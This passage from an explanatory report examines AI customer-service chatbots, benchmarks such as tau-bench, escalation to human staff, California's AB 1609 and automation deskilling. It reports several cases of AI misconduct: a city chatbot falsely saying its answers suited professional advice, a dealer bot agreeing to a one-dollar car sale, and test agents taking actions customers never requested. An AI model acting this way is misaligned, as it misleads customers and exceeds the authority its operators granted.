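*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that New York City's commissioner for small business services alluded to the Canadian case at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government". After the bot's errors became public, the city kept it online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*) and strengthened its warnings. The page now told users to double-check answers against the links and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

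Even without that contradiction, the warning undermined the purpose of the service. Owners who have to read the official page after every answer gain only some help in finding it, and they can get a quick answer only by skipping the page and risking that the answer is wrong.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot still gave different responses to identical questions. When auditors asked about disposing of business rubbish, it first replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics, but it answered in detail after they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" or changing the word order could also change the result, and the sensitivity to word order may disadvantage people who are less fluent in English.

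The city's technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The comptroller objected that the office had not divided by the number of questions users asked, and calculated that doing so would have given an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller divided the negative ratings by all ratings and put dissatisfaction at 71%, while the technology office divided them by all responses and put it at about 2.25%.

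Neither figure measures how often the bot was wrong. Annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who leave none are not necessarily satisfied. More seriously, a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. An owner who wants to refuse cash might even give the bot a thumbs-up for saying this is legal. To measure false answers, someone who knows the rules has to check a sample of conversations.

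In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the city government still uses other AI tools, so the city was rejecting this bot rather than AI in general.

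### Failures of scope

In two widely shared incidents, chatbots acted outside their intended roles. In December 2023, a chatbot on a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website agreed to sell a customer a car for one dollar, a price it had no authority to set. The following month, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore in a conversation with a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company.

Both customers had deliberately provoked the bots, so neither incident is an example of overreliance. Someone who talks a bot into offering a car for a dollar would struggle to show the reasonable reliance that Moffatt showed. The dealer's bot could only write messages, but if it had been able to complete a sale, the dealer could have lost a lot of money.

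### What the remedies can and cannot do

To keep a language model to their policies, companies usually have it answer from approved text, which engineers call grounding. They store the policies in a searchable collection. When a customer asks a question, the software retrieves the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. If a refund rule changes, a company can update the document without retraining the model.

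Grounding fails if the search finds the wrong passage, if two approved documents conflict, or if the model misreads the right passage. The MyCity chatbot had official sources and still made errors about tips and cash. If Air Canada's 90-day answer was an approved text, a grounded bot would have repeated it. Someone has to be responsible for each rule and remove old versions, because the software does not do this editorial work.

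Quoting the approved passage beside the answer makes mistakes easier to notice. To find the contradiction through the link, Moffatt would have needed a reason to look for it, then had to open another page and locate the right sentence. A quotation saying that the policy excludes requests made after travel would have shown the contradiction before the booking. Ordinary software should copy the passage from the document, because a model can alter a quotation when writing it out.

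But a customer can check the answer only against the passage on the screen. An accurate quotation from the general refund policy may leave out an exception on another page, and the customer has no way of knowing that the exception exists. Some people won't read the quotation but may still trust the answer more because it has one.

A bot can also decline to answer when the search finds no good source or the question is outside the subjects it covers. This would have been the right response to the question about Cursor's logouts. Choosing when to decline is difficult, much like choosing a threshold for sepsis alerts. Suppose a bot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A stricter setting makes it decline 60 of those, along with 150 that it would have answered correctly. The error rate among its answers falls from 10% to about 5%, but 210 customers now need help elsewhere, usually from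 an employee.

The MyCity chatbot refused too many questions and still gave too many wrong answers. In the city's own analysis, it failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered. Making such a bot more cautious would not necessarily remove its worst answers, because a model can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

The answers to many questions depend on both policy and the customer's situation. Whether a passenger can get a refund may depend on the ticket type and purchase date, so the bot needs to look these up instead of guessing or relying on the customer's description. Checking the subscription might have shown Cursor's bot that there was no device limit, but it would not have revealed the cause of the logouts unless engineers had already recorded the fault somewhere the bot could find it. Access to accounts also creates a new risk, so the bot has to verify who is asking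 before it discloses or changes anything.

Permission limits restrict what an agent can do, whatever it writes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, shows the difference between a rule that software enforces and one that the model has to follow. In its simulated airline, the booking system rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The baggage allowance appears only in the written policy, and the agent enters the number of bags that the customer must pay for, so the system accepts the number even if the agent has miscounted.

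A company could enforce more of its rules in software, for example by blocking refunds on ineligible tickets and requiring an employee to approve any refund above C$100. This limits the size of each mistaken refund, but the agent can still make mistakes within its permissions. It may cancel the wrong booking or issue a hundred small refunds to customers who weren't owed them. Permission limits also don't prevent false statements. Air Canada's bot cost the airline money by telling a customer that a refund was available, without issuing one itself.

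### Getting it right eight times in a row

A company learns little from one correct answer from its chatbot if the next customer may get a different answer. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench (tau-bench) to measure this kind of consistency. Several of them worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

In each task, a second language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer, consults a written policy and uses tools to read or change a database of orders or bookings. Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks so that the policy allows only one outcome. A program then compares the final database with that outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers the test well suited to studying reliability, partly because errors can accumulate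 over a long conversation.

The agent attempts each task several times. The measure pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeed in 36 of them, so pass^2 for that task is 36/45, or 0.80.

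If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, which researchers call pass@8, is above 99.99%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, but it is of little use to a customer, who gets one attempt and often can't tell whether it worked.

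Real agents are more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have had about a 2% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The actual rate was about 25%, so it handled some tasks dependably and often failed on others.

An average success rate doesn't show where an agent fails, which matters for design. An agent that always succeeds on nine of ten equally common kinds of request and always fails on the tenth has a success rate of 90%, and so does one that fails at random a tenth of the time. The company can stop the first agent from handling the kind of request it gets wrong, but it needs to check every case the second agent handles.

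### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better on the original types of task. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely score above 80% on the first attempt in the airline, retail and telecom tests, although at that level nearly one attempt in five may still fail.

In March 2026 Sierra added a harder test, set in a fictional bank with 698 documents. The agent has to search them for the relevant rules and procedures, and a typical task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. The table compares the best model at launch with the leading model in Sierra's later update.

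| Model in the banking test | Succeeds on the first attempt | Succeeds on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Consistency improved along with the average. When GPT-5.2 succeeded once, the chance that it would also succeed on three more attempts was about 36% (9.3/25.5), compared with about 55% for GPT-5.5. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the best score may now be higher.

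The test also helps separate finding the right policy from applying it. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, giving the model the exact documents it needed raised its success rate at launch only to about 40%. Most failures remained even with perfect retrieval, because the agent still had to understand how the rules interacted and carry out the steps in the right order. Sierra found that some models completed the requested actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card. A permission limit might not stop this, since filing disputes is part of the agent's job.

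Speech adds further errors. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code, it may fail to identify the customer and so be unable to do anything else. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice agent scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

These scores are rough guides to performance with real customers. Sierra sells the kind of product it tests, although it has published the tasks so others can check them. Outside reviewers, including a team at Amazon, found tasks with wrong or ambiguous expected answers, which Sierra has since corrected. One set of results was withdrawn from a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included some of the test questions.

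A more basic limitation is that the scoring focuses on what happens in the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. The original scoring checks that the agent's replies include the required facts, but not that everything else in them is true. An agent could therefore pass by returning the right item and stating the right refund, even if it also told the customer about a 90-day rule that does not exist.

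## Passing a customer from a chatbot to a person

Escalation means passing a customer's case from a chatbot to a person, for example when the chatbot declines a question or lacks permission to issue a refund. Some companies put an escalation button in every chat window, while others make the option so hard to find that customers give up. The choice depends partly on what managers measure.

### Containment and resolution

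The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share that end with the problem solved. If 1,000 customers contact a company and 800 never reach a person, but the bot solves the problem for only 560 of those, the company can report 80% containment even though 240 of those 800 customers left with their problems unsolved.

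Now suppose the company makes the bot escalate sooner, and that employees solve 90% of the cases they receive.

| | Escalates rarely | Escalates sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach a person | 800 | 650 |
| Solved by the bot | 560 | 550 |
| Reach a person | 200 | 350 |
| Solved by the person | 180 | 315 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 65% |
| Resolution rate | 74% | 86.5% |

Containment falls by 15 percentage points, but 125 more customers get a solution. If each conversation with an employee costs $6, the additional 150 conversations cost $900, or $7.20 for each additional problem solved. A manager might reasonably choose either setting, but one who sees only the containment rate will think the first is better.

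Containment is easy to calculate from the software's logs, but resolution is harder to measure. Customer ratings are a poor measure of it, as the dispute over New York's MyCity chatbot showed. Companies can count customers who return with the same problem, but this misses people who gave up. Checking a sample of conversations against account records is more accurate but costs more. Even then, a false answer can look like a success at first. Jake Moffatt's chat with Air Canada's bot would have counted as contained, and there was no sign of trouble until he applied for a refund six days later.

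Software suppliers can also have a financial interest in keeping customers with the chatbot. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Companies therefore avoid paying for failed automation, but Zendesk earns more when fewer conversations reach a person.

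### When to escalate

A company can set its bot to escalate in response to four triggers:

- The customer asks for a person, by pressing a button or typing "agent".
- The software has low confidence in its answer, for example because its search found no relevant policy.
- The bot has failed repeatedly, and the customer has rephrased the same question two or three times.
- The stakes are high. The company decides in advance that some subjects, such as suspected fraud, go to a person however confident the software is.

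A customer's request for a person is the simplest trigger for a handoff, because the software doesn't have to assess its own answer. But a customer who believes a false answer won't ask for a person or rephrase the question. If the software's confidence score is also high, the case reaches an employee only if its subject is on the list of high-stakes topics.

In a 2023 report, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined banks' chatbots, most of which predated today's language models. The bureau described customers stuck in loops of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person, and warned that a chatbot might not recognise when a customer was invoking a legal right. Someone who writes "I never bought this" may be starting a formal dispute without knowing the term for it, so a rule for passing high-stakes cases to a person can't rely on a list of keywords alone.

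### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a person

A simple rule is to escalate when the expected cost of the bot's error exceeds the cost of a person:

p × L > H

Here p is the chance that the bot gets the case wrong, L is the loss if it does, and H is the cost of having an employee handle the case. The rule assumes that the employee would get it right. If employees also make mistakes, p should be the bot's error rate minus the employees' error rate.

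| Request | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected cost | Decision if a person costs $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will my parcel arrive? | 10% | $5 | $0.50 | Leave it to the bot |
| I didn't make this $400 payment | 5% | $400 | $20 | Escalate |

The bot is more accurate on the disputed payment, but under the rule that case still goes to a person because an error would cost much more. With a $400 loss at stake, the company should leave the case to the bot only if its error rate is below 1.5% (6/400).

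The rule fails if the software's confidence is wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of error on the disputed payment at 1% when the true figure is 10%. The company then compares $4 with $6 and leaves the case to the bot, although the true expected cost is $40. To catch this, employees have to review some of the software's confident answers, because they can't learn from the escalated cases how often those answers are wrong.

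The rule also works badly for customers if they bear the loss. If the bot wrongly rejects the dispute, the customer loses $400, but the company may lose only goodwill, worth perhaps $20. A company that counts only its own losses compares an expected loss of $1 (5% of $20) with the $6 cost of a person, and keeps the case with the bot. More accurate estimates from the software would not change that decision. Rulings like the one against Air Canada shift some of the loss to the company, but only when a customer notices the error and pursues it.

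### Queues

The cost of a person also depends on how busy the staff are. Suppose ten employees take an average of ten minutes per case, so that together they can handle 60 cases an hour. A standard queueing model, which assumes that customers arrive at random and that cases vary in length, gives these average waits:

| Escalated cases per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 48 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 7 minutes |
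| 57 | 17 minutes |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing |

When cases rise from 48 an hour to 57, an increase of less than a fifth, the wait becomes about eight times as long. An escalation threshold that works on a quiet morning can therefore overwhelm staff after a billing fault, when many customers need help at once. Waymo's stranded cars overwhelmed staff in a similar way during the San Francisco blackout.

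The company can employ enough people for the busiest hour, book callbacks for quieter times or let urgent cases skip the queue. It can also raise the threshold for passing customers to a person when the queue is long, but the bot will then make more mistakes on the cases it keeps.

If a bot solves the easy cases, the ones that reach employees will also take longer on average. If the average rises from ten minutes to 12, the same ten people can handle only 50 cases an hour instead of 60. A company that uses only the number of contacts to calculate how many jobs it can cut will therefore tend to cut too many.

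### What should travel with the case

The employee who takes over needs to know what the customer wants, whether the bot has verified the customer's identity, what it found in the account and why it escalated. Without this information, the customer has to start again and the employee spends time repeating the bot's work. The employee also needs to know what the bot said and did. If it promised a refund, the customer will expect one, and an employee who doesn't know about the promise may contradict it or issue a second refund.

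A summary is quicker to read than a transcript, but a language model writing one can leave out or misstate something. Keeping the full conversation alongside the summary lets the employee check it. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handover triggers and case history transfer into their products.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI assistant based on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After one month, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the press release in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

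The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures because it comes closest to measuring whether problems were resolved, although customers who give up don't inquire again either. The figure of 700 agents is harder to interpret, because it implies about 3,300 conversations per agent in a month, or roughly 150 per working day. An agent who spent 11 minutes on each, one at a time, would handle about 44 in eight hours. Part of the gap may be because agents can handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting, but many of the assistant's conversations were probably also short and simple.

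In May 2025 Klarna said it had started hiring human agents again. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that this followed customer dissatisfaction and a decline in service quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that the company had "overpivoted on their AI strategy". Neither source gives a resolution rate, but Klarna had advertised its savings widely and probably would not have resumed hiring without a reason.

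Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million. According to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025), he also said that Klarna did not "believe that hiring is the right approach at this point in time", though he was speaking about the company as a whole. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to recruit agents from among Klarna's customers, who would log in when needed. This would help with peaks in demand if enough of them were available at the right time.

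In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna's revenue rose 12% from a year earlier to about $1.0 billion, and its number of active consumers rose 7% to 122 million (Klarna, 2026). The main figures in its results do not include a measure of customer service. The growth suggests that bad service has not driven customers away in large numbers. But shoppers may choose Klarna because a shop offers it at the checkout, and most may never need to contact the company.

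### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank claimed AI was reducing calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

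The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs. It apologised to the employees and let them choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The union's national secretary said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that "the damage is already done", referring to the weeks staff had spent worrying about their income.

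The Market Online reports as fact that calls increased. The bank admitted that its assessment of the jobs was wrong, but this does not mean it accepted the union's account of the calls. The union says the bank refused to be open about call volumes, which makes it hard for outsiders to determine whether calls increased.

The cuts look hard to justify even on the bank's own claim of 2,000 fewer calls a week. Forty-five people working 37.5 hours a week provide almost 1,700 hours, so those calls would have to take about 50 minutes each to occupy them all. If a call takes ten minutes, the drop would free about 330 hours, or nine full-time jobs. Breaks and follow-up work would raise that number somewhat, and the bank may have expected a larger drop later.

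The bank could have learned more about whether the voice bot was solving problems by checking how many people who spoke to it called again about the same thing. A rise in calls to staff does not show that the bot failed, because demand can grow for other reasons, and a fall could have come from callers hanging up in frustration.

### Staff cuts across the industry

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank may not be typical. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in September and October 2025 and found that 20% had cut agents because of AI. Another 55% said staffing was stable even though they were handling more customers.

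More job cuts may follow. *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (Gartner, 2025) reports, from the same survey, that over 80% of organisations expected to reduce the number of agents and that 91% of leaders were under pressure from executives to introduce AI. A later Gartner release (2026) reports that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. The layoff figure may be lower because many companies plan to leave jobs empty when people quit.

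Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank fit this forecast but are weak evidence for it, because their reversals made the news, and a company that cut jobs and did not reverse the decision would attract less attention.

None of these figures measures whether customers' problems were solved. A company could find out by randomly assigning customers to different escalation settings and checking a week later whether each customer still had the problem and how satisfied they were. Published field experiments of this kind seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues randomised real customers but measured sales.

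### California's AB 1609

California has chosen to regulate access to a person. Its governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), contains these main rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Companies | Those with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally |
| Customers | Californian residents, judged by their account address |
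| Identity | A company may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a bot if a reasonable person would probably be misled |
| Access | Customers must have a simple way to ask for a person on every customer-service channel during regular business hours |
| Response | The company must try to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give an appointment time within one business day |
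| Later waits | The company must try to keep each wait after connection to 15 minutes and all waits together to an hour |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

Instead of meeting the 15-minute limit, a company can offer every customer an appointment, so somebody who reports a problem on Friday afternoon may not speak to a person until Monday. The limit does not cover emails, web forms or voicemail. The time rules require only a "good faith effort", which a company can show by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. Emergencies and system outages are valid excuses. The law exempts hospitals' healthcare communications, credit reporting agencies and some regulated telephone and water services.

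Only public prosecutors can directly enforce California's chatbot law. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* notes that customers may still try to use the state's unfair-competition law to sue over a violation.

How much the penalties deter companies depends on what counts as one violation, which the text does not define. If each of 1,000 unanswered requests counts separately, the maximum is almost $10 million. If they count together as one later violation, it is $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Either way, the response rule gives companies a reason to pass a customer to a person only when the customer asks, so it does not help a customer who trusts a wrong answer.

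Supporters of the bill, including the Communications Workers of America, a union that sponsored it, said that chatbots wasted customers' time and replaced workers who could deal with complicated problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) said of chatbots that "Everybody hates them". It cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, though only a small minority would wait 11 minutes or more.

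Some of those 81% would be underrelying on AI, because a bot can answer many simple questions faster and just as well. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the duty to apply only after the chatbot had failed to help, but the final law has no such condition. A company can still tell customers how long the wait is and what the bot can do in the meantime, so they can decide for themselves.

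The business groups also objected to fixed time limits. In a June letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times, that employees would hurry, and that urgent cases might wait behind routine ones. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) had called an earlier five-minute limit too rigid. Lawmakers had raised the limit to 15 minutes by June, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The appointment option answers much of the objection about peak demand, since companies can schedule routine cases for quieter hours. The concern about hurried employees is harder to dismiss, because the law's time limit rewards speed without any similar reward for correct answers.

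In an earlier letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that timing rules were unnecessary because businesses don't want dissatisfied customers and so have no incentive to prolong waits. This is partly true where customers can easily leave. But a company has less incentive to shorten the queue than its customers do, because it would have to pay for more staff and the time spent waiting is theirs. This is especially so if switching to a competitor is difficult.

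CalChamber also asked whether connection to any employee would count, or only to someone qualified to solve the problem. The statute defines a customer service agent to include any employee or contractor who provides direct customer service, so a company could probably comply by connecting a fraud victim to someone who can only transfer the call. The one-hour limit on total waiting gives the company some reason to choose the right person first. But the law does not require companies to pass on the chat history, and it sets no standard for resolving the problem. An earlier version would have required companies to run a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person. That process might have shown how often escalation failed, but lawmakers removed it.

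## What long use does to human skill and attention

If a chatbot handles a company's simple requests, employees get mostly difficult ones and have fewer easy cases to practise on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Most experiments on AI advice can't test her concern because they last a single session. Testing it requires studies that follow people for months as they work with a system and, ideally, also observe them working without it.

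### Bainbridge's argument

Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator gets what remains, which is mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Skills fade without practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall.
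3. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.
4. Watching does not keep them ready. Even a motivated person can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour.
5. Automation can therefore make the hardest part of the job harder. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

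Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. A driver taking over from the automation in a Level 3 car may have only ten seconds to do the same.

She also suspected that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her paper draws on other people's experiments and has no data of its own on how fast such skills disappear.

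The claim that skills fade applies only if the system does the work instead of the person. An autopilot flies the plane, but an AI that draws a box around a suspicious spot leaves the doctor to do the rest of the examination. Bainbridge made a similar exception for plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of practice handling problems.

### Lost skill, less effort and satisfying the monitor

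People can perform worse after long use of a system for different reasons. A doctor who has lost skill will miss things without the AI even when trying hard. Another doctor may be as skilled as ever but look less carefully while the AI is on, which is a form of complacency. A driver may learn that nudging the steering wheel silences a warning and keep reading messages.

Lost skill and reduced effort need different remedies. Practice can restore a lost skill, but it won't help much if a person has stopped making an effort. For example, if a car checks only for movement of the wheel, even a skilled driver can pass the check with a nudge while paying little attention. Records of ordinary work seldom show clearly whether skill or effort has declined, so researchers would have to test people without the system and give them a strong reason to do their best.

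### The Polish colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the video during colonoscopies. Each centre switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

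The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the centres introduced AI with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the AI. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

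| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

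The main difficulty is that the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of all patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had spent less time.

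The last row of the table is another reason for caution. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, a similar gain would have brought the detection rate with the AI on to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Perhaps doctors had become less careful even with the AI's help, but a change in the patients would explain the low figure just as well.

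A few doctors may also account for much of the decline. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study. The drop among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. Unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average when researchers measure them again, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

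It is also unclear how much the decline would matter to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy was about 0.06 in both periods, but they were too rare for the study to detect a small change.

If AI did cause the decline, it more likely reduced doctors' effort than their skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma, especially as they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was also looking for polyps.

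The finding could also affect how researchers interpret trials of this software. In the second period, the AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the original 28.4%. If doctors in a trial look less carefully on the days without AI, the trial will exaggerate the benefit of having it.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In Norway, 13 doctors each performed colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it, and after it was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,013 of these colonoscopies and reports how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

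| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed measurably from its starting point. The less experienced doctors appeared to gain 4.4 points, but the three with the lowest initial rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors, so the trial provides no evidence of lasting improvement either.

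The result for experienced doctors does not rule out a loss of skill from using AI. The 95% confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software, and people who largely ignore a tool have little chance to become dependent on it.

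The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work at different stages. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might have disappeared once they stopped using AI.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors normally improve over that time, which could hide some loss from using AI. The same objection applies to their own trial, whose less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started.

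Later studies have therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out the warning in the Polish result. None of the three studies followed doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning, the group to whom Bainbridge's argument about later generations most applies.

### How Tesla drivers learned the timing of warnings

Driving studies give clearer evidence of people adapting to a monitoring system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by checking whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel.

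If the car detected no force, it displayed a message and a flashing light. Drivers who did not respond got more urgent visual signals and sounds. Eventually the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers triggered 3,858 warnings over a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. In 16 of those cases, the car locked the driver out of Autopilot, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16.

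Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Video from inside the cars showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers more often looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things during a warning and in the ten seconds before and after it. They also took their hands off again sooner once the warning had stopped. A manufacturer that looked only at escalations would miss this and conclude that drivers had become much more attentive.

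The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention, because drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of them. A driver who gets a reminder while holding the wheel and watching the road learns that the car requires a nudge. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people will nudge the wheel if they are trained to equate that with paying attention.

The researchers coded only the video from around the warnings, so the results do not show how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. They also did not measure crash risk. Several short glances away may be safer than one long one, though IIHS points out that the moments of attention between them may become too brief to be useful.

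### Volvo drivers over four weeks

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The table shows how much of their time on motorways and similar roads drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

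| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

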